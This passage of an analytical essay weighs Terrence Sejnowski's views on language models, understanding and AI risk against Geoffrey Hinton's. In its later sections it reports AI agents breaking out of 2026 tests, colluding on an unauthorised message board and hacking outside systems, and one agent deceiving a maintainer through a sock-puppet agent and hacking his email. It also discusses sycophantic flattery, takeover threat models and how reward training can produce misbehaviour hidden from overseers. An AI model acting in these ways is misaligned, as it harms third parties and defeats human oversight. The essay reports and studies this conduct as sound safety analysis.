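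Anthropic's Economic Index of January 2026, a study of how people use its Claude models, includes data similar to what Sejnowski's proposed experiment would produce. Claude estimated how many years of education a person would need to understand each prompt and each reply. Across countries, the average for prompts and the average for replies had a correlation of more than 0.9, where the maximum is 1. Sejnowski's hypothesis predicts this, but so does the fact that a prompt and its reply share a topic, such as tax law. National averages also hide differences between individual conversations, and Claude supplied both sets of scores.

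Sejnowski also warned in 2023 that chatbots take in users' views and strengthen their biases, according to the Salk Institute. He was right about this. AI researchers call it sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Some of those users had described deceiving or manipulating someone.

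Sycophancy comes partly from developers' choices. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company said one probable cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so training on their approval can teach a model to agree. A different reward can teach it to push back, so how closely a model mirrors its user isn't fixed.

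### Can a model outdo the person asking?

The strong version of the hypothesis doesn't easily explain why some models reject nonsense without being told to. One commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reported that the first ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's examples correctly without a special prompt. Kawasaki later asked ChatGPT who first walked from San Francisco to Hawaii, and it replied that nobody had, because walking across the Pacific isn't possible.

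Sejnowski answered that the model had probably "sized you up" and decided that Kawasaki was a lot smarter. When Kawasaki asked whether that made him smarter than Hofstadter, Sejnowski said only that Kawasaki's prompts were smarter. But Kawasaki and Hofstadter had asked practically the same question, about walking across a stretch of sea. If a good answer is enough to show that a prompt was smart, no result could count against the mirror hypothesis. A simpler explanation for the different answers is that OpenAI had improved the model.

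A conversation that Sejnowski uses as an example also fits the strong version poorly. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Roose's prompts helped to create this character, because he had encouraged the chatbot to confide in him and had asked about its "shadow self". But the character it improvised was nothing like him. He had not declared his love for the chatbot, and it went on questioning his marriage when he tried to change the subject.

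The clearest evidence against the strong version comes from problems that the questioner can't solve. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after posting them because of a sign error.

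A prompt that states an open problem can't contain a proof that nobody has found, however well written the prompt is and however much intelligence mathematicians needed to come up with the problem. The person typing it doesn't have the proof either, so the model must be contributing something that doesn't come from the questioner. The model made progress on only about 9% of the problems, which limits what anyone should say about its general ability, but even one new proof would be enough to show that it contributes something.

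Physics provides a similar case. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors, so on those problems the model did better than the people who set them. Each calculation was well defined and had a single final answer, so a model could do them all and still be poor at choosing what to work on.

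Sejnowski was writing about much weaker models in 2022, so it would be unfair to expect him to have foreseen these results. But the strong version was doubtful even then. GPT-3 could answer a question about how Richard I of England died whether or not the user knew the answer. The information came from its training, and a good prompt helped to retrieve it.

### Parrots and Go

Sejnowski has never thought that language models merely repeat their training text. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together according to how often those words occur together in the training text, without reference to meaning. Sejnowski replies that models can answer questions that never appeared in their training data, which requires them to generalise. He also thinks the comparison underrates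 parrots. Alex, a grey parrot trained by the scientist Irene Pepperberg, could tell her the colour and shape of a block and how many blocks there were.

Sejnowski's 2022 paper makes the argument with numbers from the game of Go. AlphaGo trained on about 10^10 of the roughly 10^170 possible board positions. If it could only look up those positions, it would soon have been unable to choose a move in a new game, so it must have learned something that also applied to positions it hadn't trained on.

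The same reasoning works for language. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the sentences in any training set, so a model that only copied whole passages couldn't hold a normal conversation for long.

The numbers rule out simple copying, but they don't show how well a system generalises. A new position may closely resemble thousands of old ones, so a program can do well by responding to the resemblance. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, largely by surrounding big groups of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. Human players could learn this tactic. KataGo had generalised well enough to beat any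 professional, but it still misjudged groups that an amateur can see are in danger.

AlphaGo's success also doesn't address the part of the objection that Emily Bender and her colleagues cared about most. They doubted that a system trained only on text could learn what words refer to. Everything that matters in a game of Go is on the board, but the word "dandelion" refers to a plant outside the text. Newer models that process images have some connection between the word and the flower, which weakens this objection.

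### What would count as understanding?

Sejnowski doesn't think anyone can settle whether language models understand yet, because nobody has defined "understand" well enough. He told Kawasaki that critics say the models don't really understand, but "we don't understand what understanding is", even in people. Skeptic's *The Future of AI*, a podcast episode with him, reports that he wants clear operational definitions, which specify what someone must observe before using a word.

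In his slides, Sejnowski applies this approach to a claim by the linguist Noam Chomsky, who wrote in 2023 that real thinking means being able to explain that an apple falls because of gravity and that any such object would fall. Sejnowski asked a GPT model what would happen if he let go of an apple. It said the apple would fall because of gravity, that any other object would do the same, and that without gravity things would float away.

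The model had passed Chomsky's test as he had described it. But falling apples are among the most familiar examples in physics, so the model could have learned this explanation from many texts. An operational test needs cases that are unlikely to appear in the model's training data.

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made small changes to standard puzzles in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one puzzle, someone who can't see inside a bag of popcorn reads a label that says "chocolate", and so expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 solved it. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still said that the person would expect chocolate. LaMDA's answers about Lucy and Ramesh would be better evidence of social understanding if Agüera y Arcas had also changed the story in small ways and checked whether the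 answers changed to match. Later models may well pass Ullman's versions, but researchers can always write new ones to test them.

Sejnowski is right that "understanding" is too vague for a single yes-or-no answer. But most of the abilities people mean by the word can be tested, such as noticing a false assumption or applying an idea in an unfamiliar setting. Today's models have many of these abilities to a high degree, and their successes in mathematics are hard to explain without something that deserves to be called understanding. That understanding may vary by task, so a model that understands a proof might still misread a joke.

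Young (2024), in *What Can AI Chatbots Teach Us About How Humans Learn?*, notes that the debate has continued among the people who build these systems. *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* (Sejnowski, 2024) returns to the mirror, but the publisher's description presents it as a question, not a finding. Much of what the book adds is practical. It suggests that ten hours of practice are enough to become good at writing prompts and passes on a technical writer's advice to ask for ten answers and develop the best one.

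The same writer found that she got better answers when she was polite, and Sejnowski says this matches his own experience. But tests don't show a consistent benefit. Another Wharton study from 2025, *Prompting is Complicated and Contingent*, found that saying "please" helped on some questions and hurt on others.

The book also describes a doctor, Gregory Moore, who asked ChatGPT how to talk to a friend with advanced cancer. ChatGPT suggested honest and gentle wording, and when Moore thanked it, it told him he was a great friend and that it cared about him. Sejnowski thinks models learn to write this way from novels, biographies and other accounts in which people comfort one another. The advice could be good, and show that ChatGPT understood what a frightened patient needs to hear, whether or not it felt anything for Moore.

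LaMDA's statements to Lemoine raise the same problem. A model can describe sadness accurately because people have often written about it, and it can claim to be sad because a question prompted it to. Better answers to questions about other people's feelings would show that a model understands feelings without showing that it has them.

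## How dangerous does he think AI is, and is his reasoning sound?

Sejnowski expects that AI will do some harm and that people will learn to live with it. He has held this view since 2018, while Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he invented the Boltzmann machine, has moved from optimism to alarm.

### Eight years of cautious optimism

In the article adapted from his 2018 book, Sejnowski wrote that recent advances in machine learning posed "a relatively modest threat compared to nuclear weapons and killer organisms". He was answering people who had begun to call AI an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. He did see that AI could learn unpleasant skills, since the poker program DeepStack had shown that a network could become "a world-class liar". His assessment was reasonable for the AI of 2018, when the best systems played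 board games and labelled pictures. But he also predicted that people would adapt to AI, and he gave no date for that forecast.

In his 2022 paper, Sejnowski also says that language models need to share human values. Children get feedback from their parents and society about good and bad behaviour, especially in adolescence, and he thought Google's LaMDA needed the same guidance. He suggested that AI systems might need a longer "childhood" to align with human values as well as people do.

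By 2024 this had become a rough training plan. Sejnowski told CXOTalk that developers should go on training a model by reward throughout its life, treat it like a child, and punish it when it does something wrong. They would also have to put values such as fairness into its goals and decide how much each one counts. One of his examples was 90% for performance and 10% for fairness:

score = 0.9 × performance + 0.1 × fairness

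Suppose a hiring program rates policies from 0 to 1 on performance and fairness, then adds the two ratings with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A policy with a performance of 0.7 and a fairness of 0.9 scores 0.72. A policy with a performance of 0.9 and a fairness of 0 scores 0.81, so the program chooses it. A weighted sum lets a system trade away any value for enough of another, so it's a poor way to build in limits that a system should never cross.

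Sejnowski's fullest public discussion of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a passage from his 2024 book, reprinted in Built In's *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* (2024). He describes an exercise in which The Economist asked 15 AI experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events such as elections and wars, about the risk of catastrophe or extinction from AI. The experts' estimates were almost ten times as high as the superforecasters', and the experts didn't change their minds when they learned what the superforecasters thought. Sejnowski comments that guesses made without data depend only on prior beliefs. This is a fair criticism of confident predictions of doom, but it applies equally to confident reassurance. He gives no probability of his own in the passage.

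Sejnowski grants that AI will have "a dark side", as physics did when it led to atomic bombs, and says that contingency plans for the worst cases are probably a good idea. But he sees no need for a moratorium. He argues that people can think about the dangers while research continues, and that if Western researchers stopped, those in other countries would carry on. He advises people to be optimistic, expect surprises and "prepare for unintended consequences".

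Sejnowski also asked in his newsletter in October 2024 whether AI is an existential threat, and in November he wrote a post on regulation subtitled "Balance Risks and Benefits". In May 2026 he discussed ChatGPT on the Eye On A.I. podcast episode *Is ChatGPT Conscious?* According to the show's description, he finds ChatGPT "not a threat to humanity" and "fundamentally empty when nobody is talking to it". Those are the show's words, and they are about ChatGPT, so we can't infer from them what he expects of more autonomous systems.

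### The argument from earlier technologies

Sejnowski's main reason for optimism is historical. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering once seemed likely to cause a catastrophe, and the internet did harm that nobody had predicted.
2. Societies found ways to control these technologies or adapt to them.
3. AI is similar in the ways that matter.
4. So societies will adapt to AI too.

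The second step relies heavily on the fact that we are still here, which is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 0.99^80, or about 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 92%. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, so they are little help in deciding which is right. And at 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war in the next century would be 63%.

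In 2018, Sejnowski was careful to write that people had prevented nuclear war "at least until now". In his 2024 book, he drops the qualification and writes as if people have found a way to control nuclear weapons.

People have controlled nuclear weapons partly by working hard at it. Governments signed treaties against testing and spreading the weapons, sent inspectors into nuclear plants, and set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. Genetic engineering is an awkward example for Sejnowski, who opposes a moratorium on AI, because its safety record began with a moratorium. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain gene-splicing experiments, and the pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the next year. The pause was part of the adaptation he is relying on, though it may not be a good model for AI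 because it was short and covered only some experiments, in a field with few laboratories and little money at stake.

Adaptation was slower and less complete in his internet example. Sejnowski says the internet's architects hoped for a purer form of democracy and didn't foresee fake news and echo chambers. Thirty years later, he told CXOTalk that he saw no easy solution to misinformation. Societies could take that long because the damage was gradual and they could keep trying solutions.

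He has a similar picture of how AI will become safe. In his 2022 paper, he puts language models at the "Wright brothers stage" and notes that engineers gradually improved flight control through crashes. This worked because plenty of people were still alive after each crash to investigate it. A permanent loss of control over AI would allow no second attempt, and the disagreement is over whether such an accident is possible.

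The third step is the weakest, because an AI agent can look for a way around its safeguards and a warhead can't. An engineered virus is a closer comparison, since it too can spread without anyone's permission, but unlike an AI agent, it can't read the safety plan.

AI could also make the older dangers worse. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would provide, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. If AI helps someone design a killer organism, it makes little sense to rank the threat from AI below the threat from killer organisms, as Sejnowski did in 2018.

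Sejnowski could answer some of this. He has never said that adaptation happens by itself, and his advice to prepare would be pointless if it did. People started worrying about AI before any catastrophe, which gives them a chance to act in time. Engineers can also retrain an AI system or test thousands of copies of it, which they can't do with a virus after its release. "We engineered it, we can fix it," he told CXOTalk, although he was talking about bias. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern deep learning and for years one of the people most alarmed by it, has become more hopeful. Fortune (2026) reports that his optimism rose "by a big margin" over a year because his latest research pointed to a solution to AI's biggest safety risks.

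This is a better argument than the historical one, but it depends on whether the safety research works and whether companies use it, and surviving the atomic bomb is little evidence about either. The earlier technologies show that societies can sometimes control dangerous inventions, which isn't enough to show that they probably will in this case.

### Where Hinton disagrees

Hinton shares most of Sejnowski's scientific beliefs, so their disagreement isn't about whether neural networks can become intelligent. In May 2023 Hinton announced that he was leaving Google and said he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. Brown reports his reasons in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Language models have far fewer connections than a brain, yet he said they know a thousand times as much as a person. Copies of a model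 can also share what they learn, whereas a physicist needs years to teach someone quantum mechanics.

Sejnowski uses the same difference in size to suggest that AI has a long way to go. If Hinton is right about how much a network can learn with each connection, AI could overtake people long before it matches the brain in size.

Sejnowski and Hinton differ more sharply over goals. Sejnowski told CXOTalk that AI was "in some way already super intelligent", because it can take in more knowledge than any person, and immediately called it a tool. Hinton expects capable systems to set subgoals, or steps towards what they have to achieve, and control is useful for almost any goal. An agent that has to keep a website running, for example, will do so more reliably if it holds all the passwords and nobody can switch it off. It doesn't need to hate anyone or have a survival instinct to seek that control.

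In his 2022 paper, Sejnowski noted that language models had no agendas, and goals were one of the seven missing pieces he wanted to add. If the lack of an agenda is one reason models are safe, his plan would remove that safeguard, and the longer childhood would have to work very well.

Hinton doubts that it would. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton said in Toronto in November 2026 that getting a system to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". A child punished for stealing may become honest or may learn to steal when nobody is around, and a parent who sees the child's behaviour only at home can't easily tell which. Sejnowski's plan puts the developer in the parent's position. In Hinton's version, a five-year-old has to supervise "an extremely tough adult".

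The two also disagree about how much time there is, which matters because people are much more likely to adapt successfully over 40 years than over four. Sejnowski told CXOTalk in 2024 that models that think by themselves were probably decades away, and that learning to control AI might take 10 or 20 years. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that AI was advancing faster than he had anticipated and that people might not have enough time to learn to live safely with superintelligence. By November 2026, he thought superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

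Sejnowski and Hinton both think a halt is unlikely, because companies compete with each other and so do countries. Sejnowski sees this as a reason not to bother with a moratorium, while Hinton sees it as part of what makes the situation dangerous.

Hinton has put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune, and called the figure a "wild guess". Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, went further at the Toronto lectures and spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano meant that AI systems would be pursuing goals and running things as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano also saw "meaningful risks" within six to 12 months.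 Sejnowski wrote in 2024 that nobody was predicting an evil superintelligence in the next six months, but he couldn't dismiss the near future so easily now.

His point about missing data also applies to these numbers, because there have been no AI takeovers to base an estimate on. But if even the low end of Hinton's guess is about right, the risk warrants much more than contingency plans.

### The break-ins of 2026

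In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted several days. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) points out that coordinating let the agents pursue goals that none could have achieved alone. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had at first reported that the agents were after the solutions to the test. METR concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the scoring worked.

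In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

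A separate case, which Christiano described in Toronto, involved plenty of deception. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software platform GitHub. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the code, and it hacked the maintainer's email. Sejnowski's remark about world-class liars now looks like one of the better predictions in his 2018 book.

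These cases support Hinton's claim that agents will adopt subgoals nobody gave them and treat people as obstacles. They also make "tool" a poor description of such systems. But the agents were trying to succeed at hacking tests, which is very different from seeking power for its own sake, and people could still investigate the agents and change the tests.

The response to the incidents gives Sejnowski some support. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them. About a week after OpenAI first reported the July break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, including how training had produced the agents' motives. OpenAI let outsiders spend six days on site for the investigation that METR published in August. In December the White House said six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors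 by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Accident investigations helped make flying safe, and this looks like the start of something similar. But the companies' commitments are voluntary, and METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

None of this can settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Hinton would expect agents to break out of tests on the way to a loss of control, but Sejnowski would also expect this from a young technology that still crashes a lot. The investigations show that people can respond to failures they have noticed and survived, but a takeover would involve systems they failed to notice or couldn't stop. Giving later models the same opportunities to break out and seeing whether they do so less often would be more informative, as would checking whether human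 overseers catch misbehaviour that a model is trying to hide.
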